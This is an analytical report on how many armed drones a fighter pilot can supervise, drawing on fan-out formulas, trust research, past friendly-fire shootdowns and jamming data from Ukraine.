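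The formula also stops being useful if jamming blocks the link completely, because the pilot can't interact with any of the drones and each one follows its lost-link rule. Partial jamming may be more confusing for the pilot, who still has drones to supervise but can't be sure which orders have reached them.

### Waiting for the pilot

A drone may need attention before the pilot can give it. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added these delays to the calculation in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). A drone can wait in a queue behind others. It can also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, or has to remember what it was doing before giving an order. In its simplest form, their refinement adds the waiting time to the interaction time:

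Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the earlier example waits 30 seconds on average, the results are much lower.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear link, no waiting | 100 s | 20 s | 0 s | 6 |
| Jamming, no waiting | 40 s | 20 s | 0 s | 3 |
| Clear link, with waiting | 100 s | 20 s | 30 s | 3 |
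| Jamming, with waiting | 40 s | 20 s | 30 s | 1.8 |

Cummings and Mitchell studied operators who supervised simulated drones but were not also flying a fighter. Including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%. The largest delays occurred when operators lost track of what was happening and didn't notice that a drone needed help. Even when the software acted by itself unless the operator objected, which should have kept queues short, capacity was 36% lower than an estimate that ignored waiting times.

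Average waiting times can also obscure the longest waits. In combat, requests are likely to arrive in bursts, because one enemy formation or one jammer can affect every drone in a team. If six CCAs ask for permission to fire at once and each decision takes 20 seconds, the pilot reaches the last request after 100 seconds. Two jets flying toward each other at 300 metres per second each would close 60 km in that time. The last drone might have lost its chance to fire long before then, or an enemy might have shot it down while it waited.

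### Too much trust and too little

The neglect time in the formula depends on the drone and its situation, but pilots act on their own estimate of it. A pilot who trusts the software too much might leave a drone alone for 100 seconds when jamming has cut the safe limit to 40. With too little trust, a pilot might check every 40 seconds on a drone that can manage for 100, and so supervise only three drones instead of six, the same loss the jammer caused in the earlier example. An enemy could benefit from either mistake and could encourage both by feeding the pilot false information.

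Experiments on trust have mostly used tasks simpler than air combat. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) studied people who had to take over a task from software. When the software had done less of the work, participants who felt more overloaded than others were less accurate after taking over. People also reacted more slowly when their workload was higher than usual for them. This is a problem for any plan that relies on the pilot to step in when the software fails, since an attack that disrupts the software would probably make the pilot busier too.

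How trust related to performance depended on how much the software did. In the 2025 experiment, when people trusted the less capable software more than they usually did, they took over more accurately. The paper suggests they may have had a better sense of when the software would go wrong. In earlier research on software that did more of the work, higher trust went with worse performance after the takeover. A CCA that finds and identifies a target and asks the pilot only for a yes or no is closer to the software in that earlier research. These results are correlations, so they don't prove that trust caused the worse performance, but they suggest that making pilots trust a drone more doesn't always help.

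In the search-and-rescue experiment in *When robots reshape teams*, mission commanders trusted their navigator significantly less when the team included a robot than when it was all human. That seems to have been too little trust, because the number of victims found didn't differ significantly (an average of 4.21 for teams with a robot and 4.72 for human teams). But the gap might be real and the experiment too small to confirm it, in which case the commanders' doubts were partly justified. They reported about the same mental workload in both conditions, so lower trust doesn't always make supervision feel harder.

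Trust can also change from one flight to the next. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined how trust formed, lasted and faded during tests of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. The paper argues that older models treat trust as too static, because both a person's trust and the level of trust needed before relying on the machine can vary with circumstances. As a case study, it is more useful for showing what to measure than for predicting how a fighter pilot will behave.

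*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (2026) uses brain activity to estimate how trust changes while people work. In the task, one person checked software's reports of troop movements from nine simulated satellites and helped guide the satellites' scans. The person could review only two reports at a time, and the display refreshed every 30 seconds, so checking all nine would take at least five rounds, or two and a half minutes.

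A cockpit that could reliably measure trust from physiological signals might warn a pilot who was approving suggestions without thinking, but the evidence so far comes from small laboratory studies. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), for example, had 12 participants with an average age of about 26. They used a different autonomous system in each of four test sessions, unlike a fighter pilot who has trained with the same drones for months.

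### Whether better technology solves the problem

Supporters of large CCA teams can reply that these limits aren't fixed, because a better interface shortens interaction time and more capable software lengthens neglect time. In the first example, cutting each interaction from 20 to 10 seconds would raise the fan-out from 6 to 11 in normal conditions and from 3 to 5 under jamming. The second increase would make up for most of the fan-out lost to jamming.

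An experiment supports this. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two. The pilots had to steer the drones along a route, search for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems. Some had an autopilot, some had audio alerts, and others had neither. Both aids reduced workload and improved performance, and the autopilot also helped pilots find targets because they no longer had to steer. However, the experiment used far fewer than eight drones and did not simulate an attack on the software.

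Today's autonomy does far more than an autopilot. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November 2026, CCAs flew in formation for the first time, using Shield AI's Hivemind software, and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range. If drones can coordinate among themselves, a pilot can give one order to the whole group. With the original figures of 100 and 20 seconds, a pilot could in theory handle six formations of four, or 24 drones.

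That calculation works only while each formation can act as one unit. If the enemy jams two of the drones or shoots one down, the pilot may suddenly have to control the remaining drones individually. The drones may also share software and sensor data, so a decoy that fools one could fool the rest. The pilot would then receive four matching reports of the same false target, which would look like strong confirmation.

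A faster interface also helps less with decisions about weapons. Suppose a pilot takes 20 seconds to approve a request, with 15 spent understanding the situation and five using the tablet. Halving the tablet time cuts the total to 17.5 seconds and raises the fan-out only from 6 to 6.7, which isn't enough for a seventh drone. A designer could save more time by having the software summarise the situation and recommend an answer. But the pilot would then rely on the software to check its own work, and the main reason for asking the pilot was that the software might be wrong.

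Longer neglect times have a similar drawback. A pilot who hasn't looked at a drone for ten minutes will need longer to understand what it is doing, so interaction time may rise as neglect time does. If the pilot seldom needs to intervene, the CCA is close to untethered in practice, even though its link works and it counts as semi-autonomous under the official rules.

Penney suggested letting pilots adjust how closely they control their CCAs during a mission, especially when the pilots are busy or confused. That would keep the drones useful while the pilot dodged a missile. It would also loosen control when the pilot was least able to notice a mistake, and an enemy able to overload the pilot could influence when that happened. A safer arrangement would let a busy pilot hand over flying, formation-keeping and jamming, but still require approval for missile launches, even if that meant missing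 some chances to fire.

The case for better technology is therefore strong for routine supervision and weaker for lethal decisions. A pilot may be able to direct the movements of eight CCAs but have time to judge shots for only two or three. The Air Force could plan for both limits, for instance by giving missiles to a few drones in each team and sensors, jammers or decoys to the others.

### Exercise Emerald Flag

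Emerald Flag, the exercise for which the CCAs flew to Florida, should provide some evidence from real cockpits. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the unit preparing CCAs for service, said it would be the drones' first live test of the whole chain of steps in an operation. Trevithick and Altman report that the drones will join older and newer fighters in a mock offensive against enemy air power. The exercise usually focuses on networks and command systems, which CCAs depend on.

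Bartlett expects to learn whether the radio and the button pilots press to designate a target work. He thinks the experience will be just as valuable for building pilots' trust in the aircraft. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, wants to study the pilots as well as the drones in such exercises. He expects changes to the mission autonomy to affect how crews need to train, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. The unit also wants pilots to be able to "debrief" with the software after a flight. That could correct both kinds of misplaced trust if the software can accurately explain its actions.

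The Air Force had published no results by 3 December. Bartlett described the CCAs' part as small. With only four real drones, no pilot can try the higher ratios unless the organisers add simulated ones. An exercise could still provide values for the fan-out formula if observers timed how long pilots left each drone alone and how long each order took, first over a clear link and then under jamming.

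Some of those numbers may disappoint the programme's supporters. Kendall has said he worries that the Air Force will treat early setbacks in Red Flag, its main air combat exercise, as an excuse to "retreat" from CCAs, according to C4ISRNET. But a finding that a pilot can manage only two armed drones under jamming would let the Air Force work out how many crewed fighters it needs to lead a fleet of 500, and wouldn't be a reason to abandon the drones.

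## When operators are misled: Patriot in 2003, USS Gettysburg in 2024 and Creech in 2011

Even a pilot supervising one drone can approve the wrong shot if the display is wrong. The best evidence comes from air defence, where crews have spent decades approving shots that software proposes. American crews shot down two friendly jets in 2003 and another in 2024, and official inquiries examined all three losses. Nothing published suggests that an enemy caused any of them, so they count as faults rather than compromises.

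### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose software uses radar data to classify each approaching object. Its operators see the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

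That night the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed an icon for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, traces the error to Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, which are based partly on how a missile flies. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

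The crew checked by sending an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The RAF inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. But the missing reply was also one of the software's criteria for classifying the aircraft as a missile. The crew were therefore rechecking part of the evidence behind the icon when they needed a separate source.

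They had few other ways to find out. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. It also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped.

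The crew had about a minute to decide according to the RAF, but less than 10 seconds according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review by an Army psychologist (Hawley, 2007). The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. The RAF inquiry found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the Patriot crew if the missile had been real, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

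The RAF inquiry found contributing causes at almost every level, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the battery's isolation and a flight route that took too little account of where the Patriots were. The crew had followed their rules. US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF's explanation is more useful for designers, because transponders will sometimes fail and air defence systems have to allow for that.

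### Two batteries with the same wrong answer

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier from central Iraq. This time more people were in a position to catch the error. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports, from Central Command's summary, that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading toward it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

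The second report should have counted for less if the two batteries could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the command centre at first considers a missile and a friendly jet equally likely, and a battery is ten times as likely to report a missile when the object is a missile as when it is a jet. The first report raises the odds of a missile to 10 to 1. A second, independent report raises them to 100 to 1. But if the second battery always makes the same mistakes as the first, its report leaves the odds at 10 to 1.

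Central Command's summary didn't explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. Both were Patriots tracking the same aircraft, so their errors probably weren't independent. The investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, so trust in software may be only part of the explanation. The summary gave no details of the violations.

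### Why crews trusted the software

Hawley attributes the Patriot crews' behaviour partly to automation bias, which he defines as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation". People with this bias monitor a system less carefully and tend to follow its recommendations. But Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they mostly did what the Army had taught them.

Their trust was also more understandable than the results suggest. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign. Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights. But they engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same period, so two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Because coalition flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, even a very rare error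 made up a large share of the engagements.

The same software's hostile labels could be much more reliable deep in enemy airspace, where most unidentified aircraft near a CCA may be hostile. A pilot has more reason to doubt them near friendly bases, where most of the traffic is on the pilot's own side.

Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying targets, but developers didn't fully fix the problem and operator training never covered it. They assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors, and nobody tested that assumption. As the software took on more of the work, the crews became supervisors, but their training still consisted largely of what an Army board called "rote drills". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that also found gaps in officers' skills. After 12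 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, they had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

The Defense Science Board sensibly recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but that wasn't enough. An extra approval step does little if the person approving can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one. In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software and a new command arrangement meant to give people a better picture of the situation. Hawley's team still saw frequent simulated friendly fire and many of the same human errors. The test unit had completed its scheduled training without reaching the required standard.

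### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had more people, more sensors and a newer combat system than the Patriot batteries. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea after Houthi forces in Yemen attacked with drones and cruise missiles. The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each.

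The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile struck, and both survived. The pilot of the second jet tried to outrun the other missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* (2025) instead reports that the ship stopped the second missile, which would mean that someone on board corrected the mistake in time. That is unlikely given the aircrew's account, in which they saw the missile's motor burn out and the missile fall into the sea.

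Several pieces of equipment had failed or were working badly. Gettysburg's IFF had been unreliable for weeks and sometimes showed old information. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, which was a normal precaution. A Navy officer later said that the IFF problem affected other ships too. It was therefore a potential common-mode failure, since a neighbouring ship might have been missing the same information. The War Zone reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system's deficiencies.

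The crew's decisions made these faults much more dangerous. People who knew about the IFF trouble hadn't properly reported it, so those on watch thought the system was working. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that they also believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and had tagged the two jets as "unknown". Gettysburg hadn't taken part in planning that day's strike and had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available.

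The investigation found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but didn't intervene forcefully, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The group's lawyer noticed that supposed missiles had "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the officer in charge of the group's watch didn't order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

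The equipment faults made the jets look suspicious, but the shots went ahead because of human decisions. This failure differed from the Tornado case, in which a small, isolated crew had almost nothing to contradict the icon. Gettysburg's captain was surrounded by people with better information, but it didn't reach him in a form that changed his mind. Even so, the Associated Press reports that the Navy made a familiar criticism, that the sailors were poorly trained and relied too much on technology.

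### The danger on the way home

In all three shootdowns, the aircraft were returning from missions, which should worry planners who want a CCA to fly home when it loses its link. The drone would approach friendly missile crews without radio contact, perhaps with a damaged transponder, and with nobody on board to call for a ceasefire or try to dodge. If jamming sends many CCAs home at once, tired crews might see a formation of unidentified aircraft approaching.

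Business Insider reported that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly launched missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper, which escaped only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

After its inquiry, the RAF recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of any IFF failure. Similar measures could give a CCA some protection, but it would have to send the warning to someone else, which it can't do without a link. Planners would therefore need to set aside a route for drones that have lost both IFF and their link, and tell every missile crew about it. Drones could be ambushed on that route, and an enemy aircraft could follow it in.

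### The malware at Creech

In September 2011, the Air Force found malware in the ground systems supporting its Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. *Wired* broke the story in October, describing a virus that recorded keystrokes, had infected computers in the drones' ground cockpits and had resisted efforts to remove it. *Wired* found no confirmed loss of classified data and no missions that the virus had stopped, according to the Associated Press (2011). Security specialists didn't know whether someone had targeted the base or the virus had arrived by accident.

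The Air Force disputed parts of this. Its statement, Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), said the malware was a common program for stealing login details, not a keylogger, and that staff had found it on portable drives used to move information between systems. It said the infected computers were part of the ground control system but separate from the flight controls, and that the malware could not send out data or corrupt files. *Wired* had also reported that senior officials learned of the infection from the news, but the Air Force said it had known all along, according to eWeek's *Air Force Claims Drone Malware Was 'Nuisance' Rather Than Serious Threat*. Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011) pointed out that the statement didn't say whether the cleanup it described had succeeded.

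The Air Force had an interest in playing the incident down, but even *Wired*'s account contained no evidence that anyone took control of a drone or showed a pilot false information. Creech is therefore weak evidence that hackers can mislead drone operators, but better evidence that malware can enter an isolated network when people carry data into it. CCAs will also depend on data that people load before take-off, such as maps, codes and mission limits. Stolen login details are more than a "nuisance", because they could help an enemy impersonate an authorised user.

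### What a deliberate deceiver could add

The Patriot and Gettysburg errors depended on several unlucky events coinciding, which an enemy could try to arrange. Jamming could block IFF replies or shared position reports while friendly aircraft were returning and crews were expecting another attack. The enemy wouldn't need to create a false target, because the real aircraft would look suspicious enough.

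An enemy could also create the same kind of agreement that made the F/A-18's attackers so confident, for instance by fooling several CCAs that share sensor data. This would not require tampering with the drone's targeting software, although an enemy might also search for situations the software misjudges, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo.

Causing repeated false alarms may be just as useful to an enemy, because they can teach a crew to doubt every warning and hesitate when a real missile arrives. Patriot crews developed this doubt in 2003 without any enemy effort. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, saw operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real, according to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). An air force can't solve the problem just by telling pilots to trust the software less.

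An enemy trying to deceive operators might still need to fool several different sensors at once, and a failed attempt could reveal the jammer's location or make crews more careful. None of these incidents shows how often a deliberate attempt would work.

### Operators who catch the error

Riggs's story also counts in the operators' favour, because people who doubt false targets are less likely to fire at them. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who saw a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, run in shouting "Don't shoot!" In that anecdote someone with outside knowledge intervened, though it doesn't establish that anyone was about to fire. Gettysburg's crew targeted a third friendly jet but never fired. They may have recognised their mistake, but the published accounts don't give the reason.

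The best-known example is from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the system showed only five missiles, far fewer than Petrov expected in a real attack, and ground radars detected nothing. Petrov had reasons from outside the satellite system to doubt the warning, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no such reasons to doubt theirs.

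Operators probably caught many more errors than the record suggests. Investigators examine shootdowns, but a crew that correctly ignores a false target may not file a report. The 2003 figures include only the errors that got through, so we can't use them to judge how good Patriot operators were at catching errors.

Taking the software away wouldn't solve the problem either, because people also misidentify aircraft on their own. During the Second World War, American gunners mistook 144 of their own transport planes for enemy raiders and destroyed 23, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989). In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes misread their display, took an Iranian airliner for a diving fighter and shot it down, according to the American Homefront Project (2025).

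### When human approval is a real check

Pilots most need information that doesn't come through the system that might be wrong. A fighter's own radar could provide it, as could a ground controller using different sensors. But if software merges everything into one icon, the pilot can't see whether the sources disagree. A better display would show which sensors supported the hostile label and whether IFF was working. On Gettysburg, even a warning that IFF was unreliable might have made the crew more cautious.

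Extra time helps only if something can change while the pilot waits. In the Tornado's case the software would probably have corrected itself, and on Gettysburg other people already had the answer. A CCA pilot may sometimes have more time than a Patriot crew, because the drone is nearer the threat and the pilot's life isn't in immediate danger. The pilot can then let the target get closer or send the drone for another look, risking the drone instead of a friendly crew. The pilot loses that extra time if the target is about to attack the fighter, or if the pilot also has to make decisions for other drones.

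Training has to include false alarms. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise confusing situations that included events they had not been briefed on. For CCA pilots, instructors could occasionally make the drone recommend an attack on a friendly aircraft and record how often pilots refuse. The exercises would also need real threats, or pilots could pass by refusing every attack. Such exercises would directly measure how well pilots decide whether to approve an attack, which counting the drones each pilot controls cannot do.

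Pilots also need to know that they won't be punished for refusing a shot. Patriot crews were under pressure to fire early, and on Gettysburg people with the authority to stop an attack didn't use it in time. A single-seat fighter has no lawyer or second officer to notice that a track is friendly, so it matters even more whether the drone needs the pilot's approval to fire or fires unless the pilot vetoes it. A pilot in doubt can prevent a shot by withholding approval, but would have to issue a veto before the missile leaves.

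## When the link fails: Russia's S-70 and Ukraine's jammed drones

A drone that has lost its link cannot receive an approval or a veto. Russia probably faced this problem on 5 October 2024, when one of its fighters shot down one of its own S-70 Okhotniks, the armed jet drone that Sukhoi designed to accompany the Su-57. CCAs have not yet been used in combat, so the S-70 is the closest example of an armed, fighter-sized drone going astray over a battlefield. But it is only one loss, and the best figures on jamming come from the small drones that both sides use in Ukraine.

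### The shootdown near Kostiantynivka

Videos filmed from the ground show two vapour trails, one behind the other. A streak of smoke leaves the rear aircraft and hits the one in front, according to The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024). ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reported that day that Ukrainian forces had claimed to have shot down a Russian warplane. The wreckage turned out to be an S-70. It had fallen near Kostiantynivka, 16–20 km inside Ukrainian-held territory, and set a house on fire.

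There is little doubt that a Russian aircraft fired the missile or that the drone was armed. In *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Jennings could not confirm from the video that the fighter was an Su-57, but noted that photographs of the crash site show part of a glide bomb.

The evidence strongly suggests that the drone's operators had lost control of it. British defence intelligence considered this likely and believed the Russians had tried everything else before firing, according to Forces News' *Russia shooting down its own drone an expensive and embarrassing failure*. Unnamed Russian officials told news channels that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the aircraft accompanying it had destroyed it for safety. The bomb doesn't rule out a test flight, because Russia often tests new equipment in combat, as TWZ's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down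 Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) points out. Neither government had commented officially when the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* appeared.

It is much less certain why Russia lost control of the S-70. Analysts cited by the BBC thought Ukrainian jamming might be the cause. A Russian blogger with good air force contacts hoped it was an onboard failure rather than an enemy takeover, but offered no evidence either way. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* repeats a claim from the website Defence Blog that, in intercepted radio calls, panicked ground commanders suggested the fighter's pilot use a wing to push the drone off course. If the calls are genuine, the drone had stopped responding to commands.

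A jammed link would not fully explain why the S-70 flew deeper into enemy territory. A drone that has only lost contact should follow its lost-link rule, and few planners would choose a rule that sends a secret prototype that way. Either the S-70 had no suitable rule or something else had gone wrong, such as its navigation or a flight computer. Jamming can also disrupt satellite navigation, so the cause could have been either a fault or Ukraine's jammers.

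It is also unclear how closely the S-70 resembled a tethered CCA that day. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*, a former senior US Air Force official said that the two jets were not working as a team, and that Russia had more likely sent the fighter to chase a stray drone. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert in Kyiv, suggested to the BBC that the fighter might have been relaying signals from a ground station to the drone. Russia may yet control drones from a fighter. In August 2026 the head of Sukhoi's design bureau said a two-seat Su-57 could serve as a control post for them, according to RIA Novosti's *Двухместный Су-57 смогут использовать как пункт управления беспилотниками* (2026).

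### Destroying a stray jet or risking its capture

When an armed jet stops responding to commands, its operators can shoot it down or keep trying to regain control. Russia had a strong reason to keep trying, since it had only three or four S-70s. But the aircraft weighs more than 20 tonnes, and if nobody had shot it down, it might have crashed on a town, or Ukraine might have captured it nearly intact.

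The Russians may have had very little time to decide whether to shoot down the S-70. A jet cruising at 250 metres per second covers 15 km in a minute, so if the S-70 crossed the front line at that speed and roughly at right angles, it reached the area where it fell in little more than a minute. Shooting slightly earlier would have dropped the wreckage on the Russian side, but would also have ended any chance of saving the aircraft.

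Waiting also put a crewed fighter at risk, because the pilot had to follow the drone into airspace full of Ukrainian air defences. Russia had only about 30 Su-57s, roughly a dozen of them set up for testing. The United States has also shot down its own stray drones. In September 2009 an American F-15E fired a missile at a Reaper that had stopped responding and was flying from Afghanistan toward Tajikistan. The missile destroyed the engine, and the operators then regained contact and steered the drone into a mountain.

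Russia's missile didn't stop Ukraine from learning about the S-70. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the outer wing landed largely intact and the engine was crushed but mostly in one piece. Ukrainian military intelligence called the aircraft the fourth prototype and listed 30 Western-made components, according to TWZ's *Russia’s S-70 Hunter Flying Wing Drone Downed In Ukraine*. A former Pentagon official saw no obvious advanced stealth technology in photographs of the wreckage, though only a laboratory could assess the materials. The official thought it possible, but unlikely, that Russia had staged the loss to mislead the West about its drones.

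In December 2011, Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone that had been flying for the CIA. Iran said its electronic warfare specialists had taken control of the aircraft. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that they had cut its links and deceived its satellite navigation so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction and said there was no sign of hostile action. The drone's condition fits a controlled landing, but a drone can also come down gently after a fault, and Iran covered the underside with banners, which may have hidden damage. Neither side published data that could settle the question. Iran later unveiled drones of a very similar shape, so the loss harmed the United States whatever caused it.

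A captured CCA could cost its owner far more than the price of the aircraft. Suppose operators have a 20% chance of regaining control of a $30 million drone by waiting another minute. Waiting saves $6 million on average. But an enemy who recovers the drone can study the radios and mission autonomy software that hundreds of other drones also carry.

Encryption can make a captured drone less useful to the enemy. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) reports that an enemy can copy hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software. Russia doesn't always encrypt its software. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, August 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition code in a drone's wreckage. A CCA could also erase its codes after losing contact,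 but if it did so too soon, it couldn't prove its identity or recognise its pilot when the link returned.

### How often piloted drones reach their targets

Both armies rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video feed and often crashes into the target. In mid-2026, CSIS called the drones' constant link to an operator a critical weakness, because most fall or drift off course without it. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200–300 metres, and larger jammers cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jamming sometimes also disrupts Ukrainian drones.

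Nobody has published a complete record of flights under jamming, so the available figures are rough. CSIS based its estimates on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. A volunteer's article in War on the Rocks reported a count from one unit. For drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* gives estimates from Oleksii Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Vyriy.

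| How the drone is controlled | Success rate | Source and date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a pilot over radio | 10–20% | CSIS, March 2025 | Interviews, not flight records |
| By a pilot over radio | 43% of flights | War on the Rocks, 2025 | One volunteer's count from one unit |
| By a pilot, then by software for the last stretch | 70–80% | CSIS, March 2025 | Some interviewees make the drones |
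| By cable, at up to 15 km | 10–30% | Militarnyi, undated | One manufacturer's estimate |
| By cable, with a 10 km spool | Up to 50% | Militarnyi, undated | One manufacturer's estimate |
| By cable, Russian units | 80% | Militarnyi, undated | Drawn from radio intercepts |

The two estimates for piloted radio drones are closer than they look. The volunteer's 43% covers only flights that took place, and it falls to 20–30% after adding the missions that commanders requested but the unit declined because of weather, technical problems or electronic interference. Operators told CSIS that small, cheap drones typically succeed on 10–15% of missions, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%.

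These figures don't show how many failures jamming caused. Drones can also miss because the video reaches the pilot two or three seconds late or hills block the signal, and a moving target is hard to hit even over a perfect link. The figures suggest that between one in ten and two in five piloted drones hit their targets in this war, and that jamming is one of several major reasons the others failed.

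### Software for the last stretch

Ukrainian companies sell small computers that take over steering a drone near the end of an attack. The pilot finds and confirms a target on the video feed, then the software tracks the target and steers the drone into it. In combat, the software can usually recognise targets from about 1 km away, well outside the range of a portable jammer. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the software has to track the target only briefly.

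CSIS credits this kind of navigation with making strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20% to 70–80%. If ordinary pilots succeed only 10% of the time, however, the improvement is seven- or eightfold. For skilled pilots, who already hit 30–50% of targets, it is 1.4- to 2.7-fold. Much of the gain may therefore come from helping ordinary pilots, and the rest from resistance to jamming.

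The 70–80% figure also allows for some inaccuracy. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", and a hit that close may disable a tank without destroying it. Three months after the CSIS paper, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) was more sceptical of both sides' AI drones. As of mid-2026, CSIS still judged that nobody had fielded a drone that could complete a whole mission by itself, though it thought Russia's V2U came closest.

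Even if the true improvement is smaller, a drone using this method can lose its link at the worst moment and still finish an attack that a person chose.

### Control through a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so radio jammers can't block them. The drone also gives off no radio signals that could reveal its position, as a Ukrainian operator told TWZ. According to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*, many such drones can share a small area without interfering with one another's signals, provided their cables don't tangle.

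According to the Atlantic Council, cable drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before its withdrawal in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did. That is evidence of a serious advantage, but it doesn't show how many drones missed, and the count of drone attacks came from videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish.

Babenko's figures suggest that defeating jammers isn't enough. At up to 15 km, Ukrainian cable drones reach their targets about as often as the ordinary radio drones in CSIS's data hit theirs. The comparison isn't exact, because units may send cable drones on longer or harder missions. DroneXL (2026) reports that the cable regularly snaps on long flights, and the crew then loses the drone. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a drone crew commander said that few models were truly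 reliable and that there was always a queue for them.

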